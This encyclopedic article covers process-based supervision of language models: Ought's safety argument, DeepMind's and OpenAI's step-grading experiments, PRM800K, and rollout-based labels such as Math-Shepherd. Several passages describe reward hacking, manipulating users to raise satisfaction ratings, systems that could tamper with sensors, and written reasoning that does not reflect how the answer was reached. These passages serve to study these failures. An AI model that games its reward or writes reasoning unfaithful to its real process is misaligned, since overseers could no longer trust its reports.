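# Process-based supervision and its dependence on reasoning written out in steps

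## What process-based supervision is

Process-based supervision trains AI systems on feedback about the intermediate steps they take to reach a result, whereas outcome-based supervision uses feedback about the final result only. The distinction applies to any system that works in several steps, whether these are lines of algebra, moves in a board game or commands that a software agent sends to a computer. According to the overview *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), researchers first developed the idea at length for mathematical problems. Maths suits it because language models write their working as text and a program can check the final answer.

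For example, suppose 30 trees give 25 planks each, a table takes 15 planks and sells for $300, and labour costs $3,000 for the whole batch. A language model might work out the profit in four written steps: 750 planks, 50 tables, $15,000 revenue, $12,000 profit. An outcome-based grader checks only the $12,000. A process-based grader checks all four figures, so a solution that counts the planks correctly but then calculates 75 tables gets credit for the planks and none for the tables.

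### Text, hidden states and rewards

Written steps like these form a chain of thought, which is reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. The text is only the visible part of the model's computation. A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Normally the model uses the last layer's hidden state to choose the next token, which becomes the next input.

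Latent reasoning skips the conversion into words. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a model with a fixed number of reserved positions before the answer, where the last hidden state at each position is used directly as the input to the next. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) calls each such vector a latent thought. The approach is attractive partly because a hidden state can hold more information than a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers at about 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much, though this doesn't measure how much reasoning a model puts into that space. In the set-up of *Unlocking the Black Box*, the training loss covers only the visible answer text, so training sets no target for what the latent thoughts should contain.

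Feedback usually reaches a model through a reward model, a second model that researchers train to score the first one's output. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a whole solution by whether its final answer is right, and a process reward model (PRM) scores each intermediate step. Researchers can use either to supply rewards during training or for best-of-N selection, where a model produces N solutions and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues warn in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that the resulting system is only as reliable as its reward model.

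An unreliable score can lead to reward hacking, in which the trained system scores well in a way its designers did not want. In the tree problem, a model could write nonsense about planks, answer $12,000 and get full marks from an outcome-based grader, though the harm would be slight. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a more worrying hypothetical, in which an assistant optimised for the total satisfaction its users report could raise its score by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

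### What a final answer can teach

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward: a system produces outputs, receives a number for each, and changes so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. One widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model in training samples a group of $G$ answers, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

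$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one answer in a group of four is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A positive advantage makes every token of an answer more probable, and a negative one less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from shifting these probabilities, and a penalty reduces the model's drift from a fixed reference copy. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs another network of comparable size to estimate how much reward to expect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO does not need this network because it compares each answer with the others in its group.

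Because the advantage applies to the whole answer, it is hard to tell which intermediate steps deserve credit or blame for the final result. This is called the credit assignment problem. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that outcome-only GRPO gives every step of a solution the same advantage. If a model gets the planks and tables right but the revenue wrong, training pushes down every line by the same 0.58, including the correct ones. This partly evens out over many samples, since correct plank counts appear more often in successful solutions, but each sample gives little information about where the error occurred. When every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

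*DeepSeekMath* also describes a process-supervised version of its algorithm. A process reward model (PRM) scores the end of each step, the algorithm normalises those scores across all steps in the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. The credit for a step therefore includes the scores of later steps as well as its own, but not those of earlier steps.

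### Ought's case for supervising process

People concerned with AI safety took up the idea mainly for reasons other than better credit assignment. Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the broader case in April 2022, in a post for Ought, an organisation then building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. In a process-based system, designers break a task into parts that people can understand, and they supervise the reasoning steps directly. Training an outcome-based system adjusts the whole system at once to improve its final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun said that almost none of their ideas were new, and that Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato deserved most of the credit for any that were.

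Ought wanted AI systems to earn trust the way engineered systems do. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and its modules, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Ought's working example was a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The steps were to clarify the question, search for papers, check each study's population, design and risk of bias, discard the weak studies and summarise the rest. A person can inspect each step without knowing what effect the supplements will have.

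Ought's standard example of a system at the outcome-based end of the spectrum is MuZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi to expert level without human data or hard-coded rules. MuZero contains a part that looks like a model of the world, but training tunes all its parts jointly for reward, so that part need not represent anything a person could interpret. Because MuZero plans without words, it is harder to supervise than a language model rewarded for its final answers, which still writes some reasoning that a supervisor can grade. Ought also uses a MuZero-style network in its sketch of a business adviser. The outcome-based adviser would learn to make trades, launch products and hire staff from the returns that followed, so it would favour decisions that look good in hindsight. The process-based adviser would imitate decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has AI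 tools for examining them. A mixed design would use predicted long-term metrics only to choose among decisions that already look about equally good in foresight.

Ought argued that, in the short term, process-based systems extend machine learning to tasks whose outcomes nobody can observe in time, such as long-range forecasts, policy decisions and AI alignment research. Outcome data for these tasks is expensive to gather at best, while data on what keeps people watching videos is plentiful. If training needs outcome data, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback and lag on the ones where Ought thought help mattered most.

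The long-term argument is about systems capable enough to game the metrics they are trained on. Nobody can write down an objective such as "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on substitutes, which do not fully separate what is good from what seems good. As systems grow more capable, more effort goes into raising the measured score. Ought expected that systems would eventually compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution if that were the easier way to raise it. This is less likely when each component of a system has a role that people understand and earns approval for filling that role.

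Both arguments require breaking the task into parts that are meaningful by themselves, and Ought acknowledged that such a breakdown is fragile. Training all the parts together almost always improves any single metric, but it soon destroys their separate meanings, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Ought suggested that an advanced process-based system might include an evaluator that rejects changes that blur a component's role, but conceded that the basin of attraction for such a system is much narrower than the one for outcome-based systems. It is also unclear why the people running the system would keep such a rule once it reduced performance.

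### Two purposes

Process supervision has two purposes, and a method can serve one without the other. Lightman and colleagues discuss both, and they base their case about accuracy on credit assignment. On hard problems most solutions contain an error, so learning that another solution failed provides little information, whereas step labels show exactly where the first error occurred. Process supervision serves this purpose if the system produces more right answers. If outcome-based training did that just as well at lower cost, accuracy would give no reason to grade steps.

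The other purpose of process supervision is to produce reasoning that a supervisor endorses independently of its results. Lightman and colleagues write that process supervision directly rewards a chain of thought that humans approve, whereas outcome supervision uses results as a proxy for good behaviour. An increase in correct answers would not show that this purpose had been achieved. In the grade-school maths experiments of Uesato and colleagues, outcome-based and process-based training led to similar rates of wrong answers, but keeping errors out of the reasoning required either process-based feedback or a reward model that imitated it. They expected a larger difference outside maths, because bad reasoning seldom leads to a correct answer in maths, while manipulating a user may well lead to a high satisfaction rating.

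Their argument about tampering shows why independence from results matters. If an assistant trains on users' ratings of its individual actions instead of an overall satisfaction score, it may still take an action that happens to change what users will want next month. But the change comes after the rating and cannot raise the reward for that action, so training does not push the assistant towards such actions. This protection disappears if raters wait to see an action's results before rating it.

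Process-based supervision also has the drawback that somebody must understand the work. Uesato and colleagues compare two ways of training a system to lay out computer chips. An outcome-based method needs measurements such as power consumption and chip area, while a process-based one needs detailed expert knowledge of how to design a layout. They generally recommend using outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

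### Judged labels and rollout labels

Whether a training method serves the second purpose depends heavily on where its step labels come from. A judged label comes from a person or model that reads the step and decides whether it is sound. A rollout label is based on how many correct final answers a model reaches when it continues the solution many times from that step. *FreePRM* (2025) divides automatic labelling methods in a similar way, into those that infer a step's correctness from final outcomes and those that use a language model as a critic.

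A judge's label and a rollout label can disagree about the same line. Suppose a model writes that 30 trees give 705 planks, and a judge marks the line wrong. To produce a rollout label, another model continues from that line ten times. Some continuations carry the error forward to 47 tables and a profit of $11,100, while others recheck the multiplication and recover. If six of the ten reach the correct answer, $12,000, the false line gets a label of 0.6. A model worse at correcting its own errors would have produced a lower label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies both problems, that rollout labels depend on which model does the sampling and that self-correction inflates them.

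Researchers accept these faults because of cost. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that human annotation of steps is difficult to scale. They add that rollout estimates take a lot of computation and can fail to reflect whether the step itself is correct. Comparisons covered in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* found that automatically generated labels can be worse than the judgments of people or language models, although keeping only the labels on which several methods agree can make them more reliable.

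A rollout label scores each step using sampled outcomes. It can help greatly with credit assignment because it shows where a solution's chances of success rose or fell. But even without noise, it would measure only how a step affects the outcome, so it cannot express approval of the step apart from its results. A manipulative step that reliably leads to a high rating would get an excellent rollout label.

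Uesato and colleagues observe that even a human grader evaluating a step may be assessing the step itself or deferring to an evaluation of its outcome. Models that act as judges can also combine step-level judgment with outcome-based training. Fan and colleagues train a model to write out its checks, a verdict on each step, and a verdict on the whole solution, and they reward it only when the overall verdict is correct. The resulting step labels are judged labels because the model reads each step, but the model was trained to judge only on outcomes.

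### What step grading assumes

Grading steps as one would in the tree problem assumes that the work divides into steps, that a grader can judge what each step contains, and that the graded steps produce the answer.

Researchers often have to arrange for a solution to be divided into steps, although the division looks trivial in this four-line example. Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to put each step on a new line so that they could separate the steps easily. The same profit can be calculated in a single expression, 30 × 25 ÷ 15 × 300 − 3,000, and a grader who sees only that and the result has one thing to mark. Latent reasoning has no line breaks. Each vector could be called a step, but it need not correspond to a single figure such as the plank count. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states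 that existing process supervision requires explicit, discrete steps, which continuous vectors do not supply.

Judged labels depend on a grader being able to assess a step's content. A person can check "750 planks" with a calculator but can't tell by looking at the 2,560 numbers in a hidden vector whether they represent 750 or 705. Uesato and colleagues noted in 2022 that people can directly supervise reasoning in natural language, unlike repeated computations among a network's internal activations, and cited MuZero as one example of the latter. Rollout labels don't require anyone to understand the step, because a model only has to continue from it and reach an answer that a program can check. Rollouts can therefore be used on hidden vectors that people can't judge, but they still provide information only about results.

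The remaining assumption, that the graded steps produce the answer, can fail even when the text is readable. A model might have met the tree problem in its training data, recall $12,000 and write four plausible lines leading to it. Rewarding those lines would teach it to write plausible steps, whether or not it uses them to reach the answer. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that a written trace need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in its activations. They said this caution applies especially where a model might deceive. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) cites later evidence that the trace and the internal reasoning can differ. One can test for this by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. If 750 planks is changed to 450, a model that relies on its written steps should go on to get 30 tables, $9,000 in revenue and $6,000 in profit. If it still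 answers $12,000, it got that figure from somewhere other than the altered line. The same test applies to latent thoughts, because placing a vector between question and answer does not guarantee that the answer depends on it.

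## Human grading of written maths steps

Line-by-line grading of maths solutions developed through two experiments, one by DeepMind in November 2022 and one by OpenAI in May 2023. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested, so the experiments' accuracy figures are still useful for comparing kinds of feedback, but not for judging what current models can do.

### DeepMind's comparison on school maths

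Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems with step-by-step solutions written by people. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can check it by matching text. The researchers trained on 7,118 problems and tested on 1,319, and every system started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" reports two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of test problems that a system gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems where human annotators find at least one wrong step. Trace error leaves out wrong answers because those are easy to catch. A tutoring program can discard a worked solution that ends in the wrong number, but it has no easy way to detect bad working that ends in the right number.

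Most of the process feedback came from the dataset's own solutions. Training a model to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning) gives it a target for every line, while outcome feedback would give it a target only for the last. The researchers also paid annotators to grade solutions written by the fine-tuned model. An annotator saw the problem, the dataset's solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step stated something incorrect, or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it. Lines before the marked step counted as correct, and that step and all later lines counted as incorrect. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test, and the researchers later discarded the ratings of four of those. The final dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 model solutions, all to problems where the model's most common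 answer was wrong.

For the outcome-based version, the researchers gave the original model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They then fine-tuned it on the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle up to five times. The five examples were the only human-written working used to train this model.

The researchers also trained two reward models. After each line, the ORM predicted whether the whole solution would end in the right answer, and the PRM predicted whether all the lines so far were correct. Because there were so few human labels, the researchers started the PRM from the trained ORM. At test time, a system wrote 96 solutions and chose among them either by majority vote on the final answer or by a vote weighted by reward-model scores. Some runs also used a reward model in training. With the ORM, the system trained on the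 highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions. With the PRM, it wrote 96 candidates for each line and kept the highest-scoring one before writing the next.

| Training of the solution writer | Choice among 96 solutions | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Human solutions, then right answers | Majority vote | 12.1% | 20.2% |
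| Right answers only | ORM | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Human solutions, then right answers | ORM | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| ORM scores only | ORM | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 3.8% | 12.9% |

### Right answers with wrong working

Outcome feedback nearly matched process feedback on final answers. With majority voting, the model trained only on correct final answers had an error rate of 23.5%, compared with 22.3% for the one trained on human-written solutions. Outcome feedback also required far less human input, with one to four tokens per question for an answer and hundreds for a written solution.

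The answer-only model's working was much worse, though. With the ORM choosing the solutions, it would get about 834 of every 1,000 problems right, but about 103 of those correct answers would come with faulty reasoning. The model trained on human solutions would get 852 right, fewer than 40 of them with faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The answer-only model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still gave the correct answer, 12.

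Training on ORM scores closed most of this gap. A model that had never imitated the human solutions, but was trained on the solutions the ORM scored highest, had a trace error of 5.5%. This is surprising because the ORM had learned only from final answers. However, Uesato and colleagues found that its line-by-line predictions agreed with the human labels 85% of the time, and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally, but warn that the result may be specific to maths.

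The human step labels also appear to have added very little in the table's results. With the same model writing the solutions, switching from the ORM to the PRM lowered trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%. When the reward models also guided training, the PRM version did slightly worse than the ORM version. The large improvements came from imitating human solutions and from using any reward model. So the finding that low trace error needs process feedback, or a reward model that approximates it, mostly reflects the effect of imitation.

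Trace error was also hard to measure. Two annotators checked each solution for 200 correctly answered problems per system. For the answer-only model with ORM selection, the trace error rate was 2.1% if both annotators had to find an error and 22.8% if one was enough. Annotators gave the same overall verdict on 87% of solutions, but because most solutions were sound, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. On the training set, where the main difficulty was finding the first error in a failed solution, kappa was 0.915. People apparently agree much more on where a failed solution goes wrong than on whether the steps behind a correct answer are good enough.

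When a system could decline the 30% of questions with the lowest reward-model scores, final-answer error fell about fivefold for the model trained on human solutions and threefold for the answer-only model. The researchers thought reliable steps might give the reward model better grounds for confidence, but did not establish this.

These results fit their general advice to use outcomes where a reliable measure exists. They give teaching and answering factual questions as examples where sound steps matter in their own right. In teaching, the steps are part of the product, and with factual questions, a reader has little reason to trust even a correct answer without seeing its sources.

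### Where the steps came from

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, far more human grading and the much harder MATH dataset. The model that wrote the solutions, which they call the generator, was a version of GPT-4 that had been trained only to predict text, then trained further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical material.

The generator had to write its solutions in separate steps before people could grade them. The researchers showed it a few solutions in the format they wanted, had it solve MATH training problems in the same style, and kept the solutions with correct answers. They then fine-tuned it on those solutions for a single pass, to teach it to put each step on a new line, not to make it better at maths. DeepMind's systems also wrote one step per line, so in both experiments a "step" was the text between two line breaks.

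Some of these lines contain very little reasoning. One of OpenAI's published solutions, to a problem about a class average, includes the sentence "I can do the arithmetic in my head or use a calculator". In DeepMind's data, an annotator failed a solution because of a blank line before the answer, although the researchers thought the solution was correct. Algebra divides fairly naturally into statements that a person can check one at a time, but the researchers decided how finely to divide the work and trained the model to write it that way.

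### PRM800K

OpenAI released the resulting dataset as PRM800K. After filtering, it contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, roughly 80 times as many labels as DeepMind had. To get enough problems, the researchers moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set and kept 500 for evaluation.

Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step was correct, reasonable in context, easy to verify and moved the solution forward. A neutral step met the first three conditions but made no progress. Any other step was negative, including a true statement that took too much work to check. The labels therefore recorded whether a person would endorse the step, which is a stricter standard than whether it is true. The neutral label let the researchers put off deciding how to treat doubtful steps, such as technically valid but poor suggestions.

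One problem in the dataset asks for the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The labeller marked the first two lines neutral, since they only restate the goal and propose factoring both numbers. The third line gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, and the labeller marked it negative. The model had written 13 more lines, which nobody labelled, and given 320,000 as its answer.

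OpenAI deliberately had its labellers stop at the first error. If a solution is correct, an outcome label and a set of step labels provide the same information, namely that every step is right. If it is wrong, the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. This keeps the comparison fairly clean. It also keeps the amount of labelling work similar in subjects without checkable answers, where a grader judging only the outcome would have to look for a mistake anyway. Stopping early also avoids the question of how to grade later lines that depend on the error. If a model gets the revenue wrong in the tree problem and then subtracts the labour cost correctly, the profit is wrong even though the subtraction is right. DeepMind's rule would mark the profit line incorrect, while OpenAI's labellers would stop before reaching it.

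Lightman and colleagues did not show their labellers the dataset's reference solutions, because they did not want to bias them towards one method. They did show them the correct final answer, which could help the labellers notice their own misunderstandings. DeepMind's annotators saw a full reference solution. In both cases, a person judged each step knowing the correct answer.

In an early phase of labelling, which produced about 5% of the data, people rated several alternative versions of each step and could write their own when all were bad. The solution then continued from a randomly selected positive step, or from a neutral one if no step was positive. These solutions often contained long runs of reasonable remarks that made little progress. The later phase used complete solutions and a form of active learning, in which the current model helps choose the examples that people label next.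 The generator wrote many solutions to each problem, the PRM scored them, and labellers received the highest-scoring solutions that had wrong answers. Because these solutions scored highly despite their wrong answers, the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. The researchers repeated this process ten times and retrained the PRM between rounds. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase ended correctly, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct, since even failed solutions usually start well.

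### From step scores to a solution score

A PRM scores every line, but choosing among solutions requires one score for each solution. DeepMind's PRM predicted whether all the lines so far were correct, so its prediction after the last line covered the whole solution. OpenAI's PRM gave each line its own probability of being correct, and the researchers multiplied these to estimate the probability that every line was correct.

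Suppose the PRM scores a solution to the tree problem at 0.98 for the planks, 0.95 for the tables, 0.40 for the revenue and 0.90 for the profit. The product is

$$0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.40 \times 0.90 \approx 0.335$$

Another rule takes the minimum, here 0.40, which depends only on the weakest line. The two rules can rank solutions quite differently. Ten lines that each score 0.90 have a product of about 0.349, barely above that of the four-line solution with a probable error, but their minimum is 0.90. Lightman and colleagues note that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. Line breaks can therefore affect a solution's score even if the mathematics stays the same.

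"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared two rules for scoring a solution, taking either the product or the minimum of its step scores, and tested each with neutral steps counted as positive or negative. All four combinations performed almost equally, solving between 77.4% and 78.2% of the test problems. The best was the product with neutral steps counted as positive.

### Results on MATH

The main test was best-of-N selection with up to 1,860 solutions per problem. Lightman and colleagues report that, with 1,860 candidates, the PRM picked a correct solution on 78.2% of problems, the ORM on 72.4%, and majority voting on 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of candidates. The researchers showcased one trigonometry problem that the generator solved about once in a thousand attempts, and the PRM still ranked a correct solution first. On the easiest fifth of problems, the ORM, unlike the PRM,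 became slightly less accurate as candidates were added, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the ORM overrated.

The PRM also did best on 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry and calculus exams and mathematics competitions, all published after the model's pretraining data was collected. It solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three Advanced Placement exams (American tests for school students taking university-level courses).

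These results do not isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models trained on different solutions. The ORM had about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the PRM had solutions picked for being misleading. So Lightman and colleagues ran a second comparison with models that had used about 200 times less pretraining compute. The large PRM replaced the human labellers, and the small reward models all trained on the same solutions. At every dataset size, the small PRMs did better than ORMs trained on final-answer checks and ORMs trained on a stricter label, under which a solution counted as correct only if the large PRM accepted every step.

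The second baseline is more informative because its labels were based on the steps, so they didn't give credit for lucky answers and lacked only the position of the first error. The process-supervised model still beat it, which is good evidence for the credit-assignment argument if the large PRM was an adequate substitute for people. In the same small-scale set-up, active learning was estimated to make labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. An attempt to retrain the selecting model along the way was unstable, and the researchers could not work out why.

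Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from DeepMind's result to scale. They found that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that a larger amount performs better. This explanation is plausible, since DeepMind's PRM had only 1,560 graded solutions. But Lightman and colleagues also used harder problems and a stronger model, and DeepMind's PRM started with everything its ORM had learned.

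### The safety claim in 2023

In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI presented the result as good for safety as well as accuracy. It repeated the paper's argument that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning people endorse. It also claimed a negative alignment tax, at least in maths. An alignment tax is the performance developers give up by using a safer method, so a negative one means the safer method also works better. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far this would extend beyond maths.

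The experiments behind the announcement never trained the generator on the PRM's scores. Apart from learning the line format, the generator stayed fixed, and the PRM only chose among its solutions. The experiments therefore could not show whether a model rewarded for each step would keep reasoning well or would learn to write lines that the PRM overrates. The PRM did overrate some lines. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball to Alice's, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The generator counted five ways of exchanging a matching colour, one for each colour, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of that colour after Alice's move. The PRM missed the error. Its steady performance on large pools of candidates is some evidence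 that it was hard to exploit, but choosing from a fixed generator's output is a much weaker test than training against the score.

OpenAI's researchers also judged the chosen solutions by their final answers alone. DeepMind had measured the quality of the working directly, and found that a system trained on PRM scores reasoned about as well as one trained on ORM scores. On the forum LessWrong, where OpenAI's announcement also appeared as *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a commentator objected that the results were about capabilities and were linked to safety only by analogy. The objection seems right about the accuracy figures. The labels did record human approval of each step, but the experiment tested whether that approval helped to find right answers.

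Neither group altered a written step to see whether the answer changed, so their results don't show whether the graded text produced the answer. The groups also set no task in which a model would benefit from manipulating someone. Uesato and colleagues listed protection against tampering among the benefits that still needed evidence.

The negative alignment tax also leaves out the cost of labour. A program can check MATH answers almost for free, while PRM800K required people to read tens of thousands of solutions line by line. Later researchers looked for ways to label steps without human graders, and some came to doubt that PRMs were worth the effort.

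## Automatic step labels: Math-Shepherd and DeepSeek-R1

Seven months after OpenAI published PRM800K, researchers from Peking University, DeepSeek and other institutions found a way to label steps without human graders. Their paper, *Math-Shepherd* (2023), defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which a computer can estimate by sampling.

### How rollout labels work

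A language model called the completer produces N continuations from a step. If $a_j$ is the final answer of continuation $j$ and $a^*$ is the correct answer, the soft label is the share of continuations that succeed:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they do not. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if they all fail:

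$$y^{\text{hard}} = \max_{j}\,\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

The PRM learns to predict these labels from the text, so scoring a new solution takes no further sampling.

Suppose a model working on the tree problem correctly finds 750 planks and then writes "750 / 15 = 45", when the right number is 50 tables. Seven of eight continuations keep the error and end with a profit of $10,500. The eighth multiplies 45 by 15, gets 675, corrects the line and reaches the correct answer of $12,000. The false step therefore gets a soft label of 0.125 and a hard label of 1, the same hard label as a perfect step.

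A step is more likely to get a hard label of 1 when more continuations are sampled. If each continuation has a 12.5% chance of recovering, the false line gets a hard label of 1 about 41% of the time with four continuations and 66% of the time with eight. A correct step can also get a hard label of 0. If a problem is so difficult that only 5% of continuations from a correct step succeed, all eight will fail about two times in three.

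Both labels therefore measure a step's potential to lead to the correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct. The completer takes the step as input, but no part of the label calculation checks the division.

### Math-Shepherd's results

The researchers had models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters each write 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH. A 7-billion-parameter completer then produced eight continuations from every step. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The researchers trained their PRMs on the hard labels, which fitted a standard language-modelling set-up, and scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step.

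A 70B model wrote 256 solutions per problem, and the PRM picked a correct one on 93.2% of GSM8K problems and 44.5% of the 500 MATH test problems. An ORM scored 91.8% and 40.4%, and majority voting scored 88.0% and 39.4%. On MATH, the PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* attributes this to having four times as much data, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4, which writes differently from the open models in the test. The comparison so far doesn't establish that rollout labels are better than human ones.

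The researchers also trained models on the PRM's scores, which OpenAI had not done. Reinforcement learning with a reward after each step raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With ORM rewards it reached 81.8% and 31.3%, about two points lower on each benchmark.

After this training, however, the PRM became less useful for choosing among the model's solutions. Before the training, its choices on the MATH test were right 37.3% of the time, against 35.1% for majority voting. Afterwards, the PRM scored 41.1% and majority voting 42.3%. The researchers thought the PRM was too weak to supervise the improved model. The model might also have learned to write steps that the PRM overrated. The accuracy figures can't show which explanation is right.

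To check the labels, the researchers graded 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70B completer with four continuations agreed with the human grades 86% of the time, and agreement fell as the number of continuations increased. This is good for an automatic method, but the problems were easy and the completer was ten times the size of the one that labelled the training data. The labels may have been much less accurate on MATH.

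### Finding errors and finding answers

In January 2025, the Qwen team at Alibaba published a more direct comparison, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The team compared PRMs trained on labels from rollouts, from a language-model judge and from people. They tested each PRM by best-of-8 selection on seven sets of problems, and on ProcessBench, where it has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that every step is correct. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a PRM can't score well by accepting or rejecting every solution.

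| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Zhang and colleagues' data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two rows with 860,000 samples give the cleanest comparison, because only the labels differ. Judged labels improved error detection by 6.4 points and lowered best-of-8 accuracy by 0.6 points. Human labels gave by far the best error detection, with the least data. The best-of-8 differences are small, and a majority vote among the same eight solutions scored 66.2%, higher than any of the four PRMs.

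The two tests give different results partly because best-of-N counts a right answer as a success even when the working is flawed. People who checked a 7B maths model's correct answers found flawed working more often on harder problems. A PRM that correctly rejects one of these solutions may lose a point in best-of-N selection.

In 259 of ProcessBench's solutions to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, the final answer is right despite a wrong step. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 1.2% of these solutions, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%. The 1.2% figure would be expected from rollout labels, because if a solution has already gone from a false step to the right answer, another continuation may well do the same, and one success is enough for a hard label of 1. DeepMind counted solutions of this kind in its trace error.

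Zhang and colleagues argue that rollout labels train something closer to a value model, which predicts eventual success, than a PRM, which evaluates the current step. The difference affects how to combine step scores. If a rollout-trained model scores each of four steps at 0.6, each score estimates the same 60% chance of success, and multiplying them gives a misleading 0.13. Using only the last step's score worked better than the product or the minimum for rollout-trained models, but worse for PRMs trained on judged labels. However, a model used this way scores the solution as a whole, as an ORM does. Several published PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, had already shifted toward behaving like ORMs, since more than 40% of the solutions they scored had their lowest score on the final step, which usually contains the answer.

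Reading the steps worked much better for finding errors than sampling from them, but rollout labels were still useful in combination with a judge. The researchers kept only the solutions where both methods located the error at the same step, about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this subset detected errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the whole set. The team's final 7B PRM, trained on a larger filtered dataset, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and found the error in 56.0% of the 259 Omni-MATH cases. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when simply prompted to check the solutions.

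### A reward for every token

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, did away with step labels altogether. Their method trains an ORM in a particular form and reads step rewards off it. It needs two language models, one that training changes, $\pi_\theta$, and a fixed reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The score of a solution $y$ depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it:

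$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

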